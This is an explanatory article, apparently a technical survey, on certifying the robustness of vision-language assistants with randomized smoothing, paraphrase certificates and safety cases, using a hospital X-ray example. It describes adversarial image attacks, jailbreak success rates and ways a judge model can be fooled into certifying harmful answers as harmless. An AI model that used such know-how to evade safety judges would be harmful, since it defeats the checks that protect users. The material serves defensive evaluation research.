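4. Use the count to calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that a new noisy copy would get that answer.
5. If p is above ½, the certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, issue no certificate.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.933) ≈ 1.5.

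To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance d. The noisy copies of the altered image form the same cloud as before, shifted by d. We don't know which copies the assistant gets wrong, so we assume the worst case, in which all of those copies lie on the side the attacker moves towards.

Along that direction, the noise is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. In the worst case, the assistant therefore gives the original answer up to a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image and the other answer beyond it. Moving the image brings this boundary closer by d, so the probability of the original answer falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This probability stays above ½ as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

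With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.933, moving the image by 0.5 can lower the probability to no less than Φ(1.5 − 1) = 0.69. Moving the image by 0.75 can lower the probability to ½, so the radius is 0.75.

The tester can't observe the true probability, only the votes. If all n copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is the solution of pⁿ = 0.001, because with any smaller probability a unanimous vote would happen less than once in 1,000 tries. These are the results for σ = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

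| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound p | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less than 0.5 to the radius. Certifying anything at this confidence level requires at least ten copies, because even nine unanimous votes give a bound below ½.

When a vote isn't unanimous, Seferis and colleagues use a standard statistical bound, the Clopper-Pearson method. If 10 of 1,000 copies disagree, p falls to about 0.976 and the radius shrinks from 1.23 to 0.99. If only 540 of the 1,000 agree, p is about 0.49, so the tester can't issue a certificate even though one answer has a majority.

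### Turning free text into votes

A vote needs a limited set of possible answers. If every distinct string counted separately, "Yes" and "Yes, there is" would split the vote. Seferis and colleagues therefore pass each answer to a judge model, in one of three ways:

- *Harmful or harmless:* The judge labels each answer, and the system votes on the label. This suits a case where a user makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses, and no small change to the image should make it comply. The certified output is a label, not a text.
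- *Robot actions:* A robot may have a short list of commands, such as "gripper-open" and "base-stop". Each command is a class, and the judge only has to correct typos.
- *Answers grouped by meaning:* The judge compares each new answer with one answer from each existing group. If two match in meaning, that group gets a vote. Otherwise, the new answer starts its own group. The system returns the answer that represents the largest group.

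Grouping by meaning would suit an assistant that writes free-text findings, but the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the judge matches "small to moderate effusion" with both "small effusion" and "moderate effusion", but doesn't match those two with each other. All three share a group if "small to moderate effusion" comes first, but if "small effusion" comes first, "moderate effusion" starts a new group. The smoothing proof assumes that each answer has a fixed class, so it would be safer to fix the list of classes before the test.

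Seferis and colleagues tested only the harmful-or-harmless version.

### Results on LLaVA

The assistant was LLaVA 1.6, and the judge was Gemma 2, a text-only model. The 40 harmful prompts came from Qi and colleagues, who had altered images to make models comply with such requests. The noise level was σ = 0.5, and the confidence level was 99.9%.

With 100 copies, the average certified radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and about 50% of the radius with 10,000. The radii for unanimous votes in the table above have almost the same ratios, 61% and 47%.

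Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which the vote is correct and the radius is at least a chosen size. Using 80–100 copies reduced certified accuracy by about 10% relative to using 1,000 copies, and by about 15% relative to using 10,000.

The copies can run in parallel. On four A100 GPUs, certification took about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 copies, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. At that speed, certifying 400 X-ray questions with 1,000 copies each would take about four hours. Seferis and colleagues note that a live service may gain less from this parallelism, because it processes requests from different users together.

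One of the four prompts shown in detail failed to certify because LLaVA's answers to the noisy images were mostly harmful. The method worked correctly, since there was no harmless majority to certify. A tester can predict such a failure from a handful of noisy copies of the image and skip the full run.

We can't infer from these results what radius to expect for X-rays. In the attacks by Qi and colleagues, the image can be unrelated to the request, so an assistant may refuse even when it can't see the image clearly. But finding a small effusion requires detail that heavy noise may hide. At σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is half the range from black to white.

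An assistant that can't see anything through the noise may answer "no" every time. All the votes would then agree, and the "no" would get the largest radius possible for that number of copies.

### The guarantee belongs to the vote

The certificate covers the smoothed model, which adds noise to many copies of the image, runs the assistant on each copy and returns the majority answer. If the hospital certifies the smoothed model but sends each X-ray to the original assistant once, the certificate does not cover the answers its doctors receive.

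Suppose the original assistant fails on one altered X-ray and almost nothing else. Random noise will almost never produce that exact image, so the vote is nearly unanimous and the smoothed model gets a large radius. An attacker who sends the altered X-ray to the original assistant still gets the wrong answer.

Seferis and colleagues explain this distinction when they introduce smoothing, but they later describe the radius as a lower bound on the robustness of "the original VLM", which is wrong if taken literally.

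Even the smoothed model can make mistakes inside the radius if it uses a limited number of copies. The original answer provably keeps a probability above ½ there, but near the edge that probability may be only 51%, and a vote among 100 copies could easily go the other way. A deployed system needs either enough copies to make the vote reliable or a rule for declining to answer when the vote is close.

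The certificate also holds only for the prompt used in the test, so each paraphrase would need its own.

### When the judge has a blind spot

Judge models make mistakes, and Seferis and colleagues account for this with an error rate ε. They assume that the judge is equally likely to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one and the reverse. If p is now the true probability of a harmless answer, the judge reports "harmless" with probability

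q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε,

which rearranges to p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Errors of this kind move the vote closer to an even split. If 90% of the answers are harmless and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, it labels 86% harmless. With σ = 0.5 and enough copies to ignore sampling error, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.54. The tester can therefore ignore the judge's errors and still get a valid but smaller radius. Seferis and colleagues prove that this holds for any error rate below 50%, as long as the lower bound on q is above ½.

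The result depends on the errors being symmetric. Suppose the assistant gives 4,000 harmless answers and 6,000 harmful ones across 10,000 copies. The judge recognizes every harmless answer, but passes half of the harmful ones because they begin with a polite warning:

| True content | Answers | Judge says "harmless" | Judge says "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Harmful | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
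| Total | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |

The judge's error rate is 30%, well within the limit. But the tester now issues a "harmless" certificate with a radius of 0.24 for a system that usually gives harmful answers. Correcting for the error rate with the formula makes this worse, raising the lower bound from 0.686 to 0.96 and the radius from 0.24 to 0.90.

The certificate still proves that the majority label from this judge will remain "harmless" within the radius, but the answers could be harmful.

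A one-sided limit on the judge's errors would repair the argument. If the judge passes at most a share β of harmful answers, then p is at least (q − β)/(1 − β). In the example, β = 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.37, so the tester correctly refuses to certify. When the judge is good, the correction shrinks the radius only slightly. With 1,000 unanimous votes and β = 0.05, the radius falls from 1.23 to 1.22.

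Knowing β is difficult because it has to hold for the answers to this prompt and this image. A judge that passes 5% of harmful answers on average may pass half of those in a particular style.

Attackers may also target the judge. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that rate an image's quality or safety, and found that small changes to the image could inflate the scores of several kinds of judge. Their own attack alters the image so that the judge is more likely to answer "Yes" to simple questions about it, and so that the judge's internal representation of it resembles those of high-scoring images.

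Gemma 2 isn't exposed to this attack in the LLaVA experiments because it reads only the assistant's answer, so an altered image can affect it only by changing that answer. But a judge that doesn't see the image can't tell whether the answer fits it. "There is no effusion" looks harmless even when the X-ray shows one. To check the answer against the X-ray, the judge has to see it, and an attacker can then alter the X-ray to influence the judge directly. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which specially written text manipulated text-only judges.

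### Certified changes are much smaller than typical attacks

CroPA changed each pixel by up to 16 grey levels, or 16/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the attacker changes all of them by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the change is

(16/255) × √150,528 ≈ 24.3.

The largest radius in the table was 1.60, about one-fifteenth of that. The same attack is longer on a larger image, about 111 for a 1024×1024 colour image.

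A radius of 1.60 covers a uniform change of only about one grey level. It also covers the rounding that occurs when software saves an image with whole-number grey levels, which changes each value by at most half a level, for a total length of at most 0.76. It doesn't cover turning a single pixel from black to white in a colour image, because that changes three values by 1 each and has a length of √3, or 1.73.

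More computing power won't close the gap. Certifying a radius of 24.3 with σ = 0.5 would take at least 10⁵⁰⁰ unanimous copies. Keeping to 10,000 copies would require raising the noise to σ = 7.6, over seven times the range from black to white, which would leave nothing of the X-ray visible.

Noise at σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194 on this image, much larger than the attack, but it is spread over 150,528 independent directions. Along the direction the attacker chooses, its standard deviation is only 0.5, and the radius depends on that figure.

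The smoothed model may still resist an attack beyond the certified radius, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Seferis and colleagues present their method as a provable defence against image attacks like those used by Qi and colleagues. To support that claim for a particular attack, they would have to show that the size of its change to the image is below the certified radius, and they don't report this comparison.

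### Certifying the encoding instead of the answer

In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) certify the image encoder rather than the whole assistant. Their smoothed encoder encodes many noisy copies of an image and averages the resulting vectors. This guarantees that its vector for an altered image points in roughly the same direction as the original encoder's vector for the clean image.

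They measure this with cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). Let c be the average similarity between the encoder's vector for the clean image and its vectors for noisy copies, and let S = (1 + c)/2, so that S lies between 0 and 1. For any change of Euclidean length up to d, the similarity is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − d/σ) − 1,

as long as Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than d/σ. The argument is the one from the vote, with S in place of p. If c = 0.90, then S = 0.95, and with σ = 0.5 a change of length 0.25 leaves a similarity of at least 0.75.

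Ordinary encoders are too sensitive to noise for this to guarantee much. Xia and colleagues therefore add two small networks, one that removes noise from the image and one that adjusts the encoder's output. The encoder itself stays the same. They tested the method on 2,500 ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies of each. The radius here is the largest change for which the similarity is certain to stay at 0.5 or more:

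| Encoder | Average radius, encoder alone | Average radius, with added networks | Images certified at 0.5, with added networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 22.0% |

Xia and colleagues estimate S from the noisy copies, but they describe a lower confidence bound only for the standard voting method they use as a comparison. Without such a bound on S, the radii are estimates rather than certificates with a stated confidence. Adding a bound would reduce the radii somewhat. In the example with S = 0.95, a simple 99.9% bound reduces the radius from 0.49 to 0.41.

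The true limits are probably larger than the certified ones. Hardly any images were certified at a distance of 0.75 (0.8% for CLIP), yet the strongest attack that Xia and colleagues tried on CLIP's vectors failed on every image at a distance of 1. The attacks varied greatly in strength. At a distance of 8, a standard gradient attack left 79.8% of CLIP's vectors above a similarity of 0.5, while a version that adjusts its step size left only 5.4%.

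A bound on the vector gives a bound on the decision only if the decision is based on cosine similarity. Xia and colleagues certified CLIP's decisions on two such tasks. At a distance of 0.5, they certified 72.6% of decisions when CLIP sorted photographs into 50 classes, but only 3.6% at the same noise level when it picked the matching caption from a large collection. Many captions resemble one another, so a small shift in the vector can change which one is closest. Distinguishing a small effusion from a normal X-ray may be more like the caption task than the sorting task.

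An assistant that writes text has no such bound on its decision. In most designs, a guarantee about the encoding holds whatever the user asks, but nobody has proved how much the language model's answer can change when the similarity falls to 0.5. The certified vector in these experiments also summarizes the whole image, whereas an assistant typically uses a grid of visual tokens. A small but important region could change a great deal while the summary stays similar.

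Xia and colleagues therefore tested assistants with attacks. They smoothed the encoder of LLaVA-1.5 with only eight noisy copies, which added about 0.36 seconds per image, and allowed changes of 16 grey levels. These are the accuracies under an attack called FOA:

| Task | Clean, original model | Attacked, original model | Attacked, smoothed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 92% | 1% | 65% |
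| Classification | 92.4% | 3.8% | 87.2% |
| Science questions | 54% | 22% | 43% |

These improvements are large, but they were measured against particular attacks, at distances far beyond any certified radius. When the attacker could change each pixel by 32 grey levels, classification accuracy with the smoothed encoder fell from 87.2% to 35.2%.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees mainly cover image changes limited by Euclidean distance, not changes limited at each pixel or changes to the image's meaning. They also say that the guarantees for decisions may not carry over to open-ended text.

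### Certifying changes of shape or style

Some changes that matter in practice, such as a different viewpoint, alter nearly every pixel and fall far outside a Euclidean radius. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, ICML, 2026) certifies CLIP against such changes. CLIP converts images and texts into vectors in the same space and classifies an image by finding the label whose vector is closest to the image's.

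The tester describes a change with two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", whose vectors define a plane. The method splits the image's vector into a part in this plane and a part perpendicular to it. It then rotates the part in the plane by an angle φ, from the first prompt's vector towards the second's. The perpendicular part, which represents everything else about the image, stays the same.

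For any two labels, the difference between their scores along this path has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C. The decision can change only where this difference is zero, so the method solves for those angles. This gives exact intervals without noise or sampling. In one example, the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the path and then becomes "samosa".

The certificate is exact for the path of vectors, but a real image of a triangular gyoza may have a vector that lies off the path. To allow for this, Yang, Montague and colleagues add a margin of error δ, the largest distance the real vector may lie from the path. The decision is safe at a given angle if the winning label's lead over every other label exceeds δ times the distance between the two labels' vectors.

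Yang, Montague and colleagues assume that a matching image and text are at most δ apart, but they leave the tester to choose δ and don't estimate it from real images. The lead can never exceed the distance between the labels' vectors, so the method certifies nothing when δ is 1 or more. A distance of 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5, so matching pairs must be more similar than that for the method to certify anything. The researchers acknowledge that the bound may become too cautious when a model places images and texts far apart, which is a known problem with models of this type.

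Yang, Montague and colleagues also compared the path with sequences of images that show the intended change, measuring the share of each over which the original label survives. For car colour, the two shares differed by 11.3 percentage points on average, compared with 32.8 for an older method that blends two images. For the viewpoint of aircraft, they differed by 26.8 points. Some of the differences were zero, but the researchers point out that this can happen because the label never changes in the images, in which case it is weak evidence that the method finds the right boundary.

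For chest X-rays, a tester could use this method to check how far CLIP's vector can move from "a chest X-ray" towards "a blurred chest X-ray" before the label changes. The result wouldn't cover every blurred X-ray or apply to an assistant that writes its own answers. Yang, Montague and colleagues warn against treating their results as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical use.

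## How can a guarantee be extended from one wording to many?

An image certificate for "Is there a pleural effusion?" doesn't cover "Can you see a pleural effusion?", even on the same X-ray. For the second wording, the smoothed model might have an equally large certified radius, or it might give the opposite answer.

A tester can certify every phrasing on a list, or derive one phrasing's certificate from another's. A tester can also draw phrasings at random and estimate an upper bound on the share that fail, but the bound guarantees nothing about any particular wording.

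### Certifying every phrasing on a list

The tester runs the smoothing procedure separately for each phrasing t₁, …, tₘ. If every run gives the same decision, with radii R₁, …, Rₘ, that decision holds for every phrasing on the list as long as the image changes by less than the smallest radius.

The tester also has to account for the chance of error adding up across certificates. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 20 is wrong could be as high as 2%. To keep the total to at most 0.1%, the tester allows each certificate only a 0.1%/20 = 0.005% chance of error. If all 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound p then solves p¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.00005.

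These are the results for σ = 0.5 and a total error of 0.1%, if all 1,000 copies agree for every phrasing. The times assume the speed that Seferis and colleagues measured on four GPUs:

| Phrasings on the list | Lower bound p | Certified radius | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 38 seconds |
| 20 | 0.9901 | 1.17 | 13 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.9863 | 1.10 | 10.6 hours |

The radius shrinks slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the allowed error. Using about 1,430 copies per phrasing instead of 1,000 would bring the radius for the list of 20 back to 1.23. The main drawback is computing time, which grows in proportion to the length of the list.

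The error calculation doesn't require the 20 tests to be independent, so the tester can use the same noisy copies for every phrasing. If the visual tokens don't depend on the question, the image encoder needs to process each copy only once. The language model still has to produce 20,000 answers.

The phrasing with the smallest radius sets the radius for the whole list. If all 20 votes are unanimous, that radius is 1.17, but it falls to 0.95 if 10 of 1,000 copies disagree on one phrasing. If the vote on that phrasing goes the other way, the list has no certificate. The tester can remove the phrasing and certify the other 19, but should still divide the allowed error by 20 because the removal depended on the results.

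*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much computation such lists can require. It certifies the detection of harmful prompts against changed tokens and added suffixes, using a million random samples for each of 50 prompts. Certifying all 50 took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. Each certificate has a 1% chance of error, and the paper explicitly doesn't claim 99% confidence for all 50 together. Adding up the errors guarantees only 50% joint confidence. Guaranteeing 99% this way would require an error of at most 0.02% per prompt.

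### Reusing the certificate of another prompt

In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid certifying from scratch for every prompt. They used CLIP as an image classifier. A user can define its labels with prompts such as "a picture of a ship", and a different template gives a different classifier.

Their method has four steps:

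1. Certify a known prompt with 100,000 noisy copies of the image. Save the lower bound p and the random seeds that produced the noise.
2. Run the new prompt on 10,000 of the same copies.
3. Count how often the two prompts lead to different labels, and calculate an upper bound ζ on the true rate of disagreement.
4. If p − ζ is above ½, the new prompt has a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ).

Switching to the new prompt can remove the original label only from copies where the two prompts produce different labels, so the new prompt gives the original label with probability at least p − ζ. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.90 and ζ = 0.01, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.61.

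Reusing the known prompt's certificate helps most when the vote is split but the two prompts agree. Suppose the known prompt has p = 0.90 and the new one gives the same label on all of 1,000 shared copies. At 99.9% confidence, ζ is 0.7% and the radius is 0.62. Certifying the new prompt from scratch, with 900 of those 1,000 copies getting the winning label, would give a radius of only 0.56. Reuse gains nothing when the votes are unanimous.

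Nirala and colleagues tried matching a new prompt to the known prompt with the closest text vector, but found that prompts with a cosine similarity above 0.98 could still have very different values of p. Both wordings therefore need to be run, even when their vectors are close.

For each image, they instead looked for the known prompt whose votes best matched the new prompt's. They split 80 standard prompts into 70 known and 10 new ones. At σ = 0.25, only about 30% of 500 images had a known prompt that disagreed with the new one less than 1% of the time. The rest needed full certification. The method ran between 0.94 and 3.27 times as fast as certifying from scratch, with the smallest gains at high noise, where prompts disagree more.

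The published algorithm also has a statistical gap. It selects the best match among 70 prompts and then calculates ζ from the same copies, without allowing for the possibility that the selected prompt looked best partly by luck. Dividing the allowed error by 70, as for a list, would fix this with little drawback.

Nirala and colleagues saved much more time with a simpler method. CLIP's vector for an image doesn't depend on the prompt, so they stored the vectors for all 100,000 noisy copies. Certifying a new prompt then took about 1.4 seconds instead of 67, and the radius was exactly the same. The stored vectors take about 205 MB per image. An even faster version replaces them with a fitted normal distribution, but it has no proof, and it sometimes overstated the radius until the researchers lowered p by 1%.

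These savings don't carry over directly to an assistant that writes text. In CLIP, the prompt matters only in the last step, a quick comparison of vectors. An assistant can store the visual tokens in the same way, but its language model, which usually makes up most of the assistant, must process them again for every phrasing and every noisy copy.

The p − ζ calculation would remain valid for yes-or-no decisions. For longer answers, the tester would need a fixed list of classes that applies to both phrasings, and a judge model to sort the answers into those classes.

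### Drawing phrasings at random

A list of 20 phrasings leaves out nearly everything that doctors might type. If the hospital has a record of real questions, a tester can test the assistant on a random sample of them and estimate how it will do on the rest.

Suppose k independently drawn phrasings produce no failure. If the true failure rate were r, the chance of this would be (1 − r)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on r at 95% confidence:

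| Random phrasings without a failure | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The size of the record doesn't matter, but any failure weakens the result. One failure in 299 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The tester can combine this with image certificates by counting a phrasing as a failure if the certified radius with that phrasing is below, say, 0.5. If 299 random phrasings from a source all reach that radius on one X-ray, then, at 95% confidence, at most about 1% of phrasings from that source fall short on that X-ray. At the speed above, with 1,000 copies per phrasing, this would take just over three hours.

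The guarantee does not hold against someone who chooses the phrasing. If doctors could plausibly use 10,000 phrasings equally often, up to 99 could fail even with a failure rate below 1%, and an attacker needs only one of them. Even an attacker who draws phrasings at random from the same source has a 95% chance of finding a failure within 299 tries if the rate is 1%. A search that learns from earlier attempts may need far fewer.

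Including attacks in the sample doesn't extend the guarantee to new kinds of attack. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) notes that the prompts behind this type of guarantee may include attempts to bypass a model's safety training, but their distribution has to stay the same between certification and use. An attacker who studies the certified system and invents a new kind of prompt breaks that condition.

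### Published certificates for prompts and conversations

Several groups have used random draws to certify language models. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) put random prefixes before sets of prompts about different demographic groups and bounded the probability of an unbiased response. Chaudhary and others later applied the approach to reading comprehension.

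In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) certified whole conversations. They linked harmful questions with similar meanings into a network and drew random paths through it. Each path became a conversation, and a judge model checked whether any response was harmful. For the worst model, the certified lower bound on the risk of a harmful response was as high as 70%.

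A high lower bound like this on the failure rate is strong evidence against a model, because it means failures are common even when no attacker is adapting to the model's answers. A low upper bound from the same test would be much weaker evidence of safety, because different questions could give a different result.

Certifying each turn separately gives a guarantee that weakens as the conversation gets longer. If each turn is safe with probability at least p, whatever came before it, then all k turns are safe with probability at least pᵏ, which is only 82% for p = 0.99 and 20 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this bound by grouping similar conversation states and treating the risk within a group separately from the risk of moving between groups. A tester can avoid the problem by drawing whole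 conversations. If the tester draws 299 and none fails, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of conversations fail, however long they are, provided that future conversations come from the same source.

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, extended random-draw certification to models that take images. They generated driving scenes in a simulator and asked the same question about each, aiming for 200 scenes per test. For "Is a right turn possible?", they certified with 95% confidence that Qwen2-VL-7B answers correctly 78–88% of the time in clear weather, but only 3–10% in heavy rain.

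The researchers describe the result in the rain as unsafe. But the correct answer in this test was always "yes", and in their example the model replied that "a right turn is not advisable" because of poor visibility. It seems to have addressed whether the turn was wise instead of whether it was possible. Asking "Is the road to the right clear?" might have given a very different result. The certificate covers new scenes of the same kind, but only with the original wording. To cover rewording too, the researchers would have to draw a random phrasing along with each scene.

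Another experiment in *Lumos* shows that the result also depends on which answers the tester counts. The text-only model Qwen-3 (4B) received prompts designed to make it reveal an email address. With one answer per prompt at the model's default settings, the certified probability of keeping the address private was 94–99%. When the researchers considered every answer the model could generate, the bounds on that probability averaged 52–76%.

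The second figure comes from *BEAVER* (2025), a tool that calculates bounds for each prompt without sampling answers. These bounds are certain, but the conclusion about prompts in general is statistical. In a separate test with 300 random prompts, *BEAVER* found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in its privacy test were risky for each of five models.

Any result that relies on a judge model inherits the judge's mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a way to certify models with imperfect judges, using a set of human-labelled answers. Its guarantees are relative to those labels, so any bias in the labels carries over. For paraphrases, the tester would similarly need doctors to label which rewordings keep the meaning.

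### The Retention Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Retention Score*, propose a certificate against harmful answers for multimodal assistants, with one version for images and one for wordings. The wording version keeps the image fixed and works as follows:

1. A paraphrase generator rewrites each harmful request many times. The experiments used 20 requests with 50 paraphrases each.
2. A second model, BART, turns each paraphrase into a vector and then back into text.
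3. The assistant answers the text, and a judge gives the probabilities a that the answer is harmless and b that it is harmful.
4. The paraphrase scores √(π/2) × (a − b), or zero if b is larger. The Retention Score is the average over all paraphrases and requests.

The score runs from 0 to about 1.25. According to the paper's theorem, the answer stays harmless if the request's vector changes by less than the score, where "harmless" means the judge gives that label a probability of at least 0.5. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of paraphrases, and the paper gives no confidence bound for using only 50.

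Even with unlimited paraphrases, an average can't certify each request. Suppose the assistant firmly refuses one request, which scores 1.25, and barely refuses another, which scores 0.05. The theorem would give both requests a radius of 0.65, the average. A certificate for the list would have to use the smaller score, 0.05.

The score also depends heavily on the generator. If the generator returned the same paraphrase every time and the assistant always refused it, the score would be 1.25, whatever the assistant did with other wordings. The proof relies on a result about normally distributed noise added directly to the input, as in randomized smoothing. A generator that turns noise into sentences might not spread them around the original in the same way, so the theorem needs a further assumption about the generator.

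A hospital also can't tell which wordings a radius in BART's vector space covers, because it may exclude a faithful paraphrase and include a sentence with a different meaning. Some of the generated paraphrases were poor, such as "What are viruss that infect and destroys data?" Li, Chen and Ho acknowledge that a limit on the number of changed words would be more useful against attacks that replace words.

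The score may still be useful for ranking models. These are the results for wordings, with the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that searches for text to add to the request:

| Model | Retention Score for wordings | AutoDAN success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.342 | 9.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.207 | 46.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.164 | 84.5% |

The rankings match, but with three models this would happen by chance one time in six. Calculating the score took about half as long as the attack. LLaVA had the best score for wordings and the worst for images, so neither version can replace the other. Given the gaps in the proof, we should treat both as sampled tests.

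### Restricting the wording or voting over it

Since users can type almost anything, a hospital might do better to change the system than to certify every wording. It could, for example, allow only approved phrasings. The doctor picks "pleural effusion" from a menu, and the software always sends "Is there a pleural effusion?" Nobody can reword the question, so one image certificate per finding is enough.

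The hospital would still need a new certificate for each X-ray, and would still have no proof that the answer is correct. The rest of the prompt must stay fixed too, because adding a patient's history or an earlier question would change the input. Doctors also couldn't ask about anything that isn't on the menu.

If doctors type freely and software matches their questions to the menu, the problem comes back, because the matching step may also be sensitive to wording. This may be partly why Sadanandan and Behzadan's question template removed only some of the flips.

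The other option is for the system to paraphrase each question several times, answer every version and return the majority answer. If each of 11 paraphrases independently had a 20% chance of a wrong answer, the majority would be wrong only 1.2% of the time. But errors cluster on difficult images, so the benefit would be smaller.

A vote over paraphrases resembles randomized smoothing, but the smoothing proof requires knowing how much the distributions of noisy copies overlap when an image changes slightly. We don't know how much the distributions of generated paraphrases overlap when a question is reworded. Suppose 90% of the paraphrases of one question lead to "yes". If rewording the question changes the probability of any group of paraphrases by at most 0.3, at least 60% will still lead to "yes" and the majority answer stays the same. If the limit is 0.5, the share could fall to 40% and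 the answer could change. None of the methods above proves such a limit for a paraphrase generator.

The hospital can avoid this problem by combining the menu with the vote. For each finding, it fixes 20 paraphrases in advance, and the system pairs every noisy copy of the X-ray with one of them at random. The usual radius formula then applies to the combined vote, and the hospital computes one certificate instead of 20.

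This certificate covers the vote but not each paraphrase. If 19 paraphrases always lead to "yes" and one always leads to "no", 95% of the votes are "yes" and the radius is about 0.82, even though one wording gives the wrong answer on the unaltered X-ray. That is acceptable if doctors see only the majority decision.

Someone still has to check that the 20 paraphrases mean the same thing, and the majority answer can be wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer to every wording, in which case a vote would return that answer.

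## What would a safety certifier need that these methods do not yet supply?

A smoothing certificate is a proof about one image and one prompt, and it holds even if the certified answer is wrong. A safety certifier, usually a regulator or an independent body, has to judge whether a whole system is acceptable for a stated use.

If a hospital has image certificates for 1,000 X-rays, the certifier still has to find out whether the assistant's answers are right, whether doctors will use the tested wordings, and what happens to a patient when the assistant is wrong.

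### Claims, arguments and evidence

Industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power use safety cases to justify this kind of judgement. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Its basic parts are claims that can be true or false, evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

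For example, a hospital might claim that its assistant misses fewer than 1% of effusions, and offer as evidence a test on 299 effusions with no misses. The argument is that the tester drew the 299 cases at random from the hospital's patients. If the tester had picked unusually clear X-rays instead, the same result would not support the claim.

Traditional safety cases rely on a detailed specification and parts that behave predictably. Lee and colleagues explain why AI systems fit this approach poorly. Their behaviour varies with the prompt, and developers discover some of their abilities only after training. Developers often have no reliable correct answer to test against, so they can argue only that the system is no worse than an existing one. The underlying model may also come from another company, whose updates the system owner doesn't control.

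*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a camera-based driving system that follows instructions in ordinary language. The researchers began with a hazard analysis, which car engineers already use. It lists the system's functions, considers how each could fail in a given situation, and rates how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They used nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing.

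A standard hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so they added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. From this they developed two reusable argument patterns, one to show that a car rejects dangerous instructions and one to show that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary because a car could be safe by rejecting every instruction, but it would then be useless.

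The patterns organize the argument but don't provide the evidence, so the safety analyst has to find support for each of the most detailed claims in the system's documentation. The SimLingo case also applies only to a simulator, and Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work. The published patterns don't yet address the possibility that a car rejects "reverse now" but accepts "back up a little" with the same pedestrian behind it.

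### What the rules require

The main EU rule on robustness is Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people. They must also withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities, and providers must take measures against adversarial inputs "where appropriate".

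Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret "robustness" in the article as covering unintentional causes and "cybersecurity" as covering deliberate attacks. A doctor's innocent rewording would then fall under robustness, and an altered X-ray under cybersecurity. They also note that "as resilient as possible", the standard for robustness, is stricter than "resilient", the standard for cybersecurity. If so, providers have a stronger duty to handle ordinary paraphrases than attacks, although the research on certificates concentrates on attacks.

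Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds for robustness, such as a maximum flip rate, a minimum certified radius or a confidence level. It requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its robustness. Nolte and colleagues explain that the appropriate level of robustness depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that the Act allows some remaining risk.

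They also warn that the choice of metric can make a system look more robust than it is. Researchers often measure robustness as the difference in accuracy between ordinary and altered inputs. By that measure, the made-up assistant that scored 62.5% on both wordings would be perfectly robust, even though the rewording changed half of its answers.

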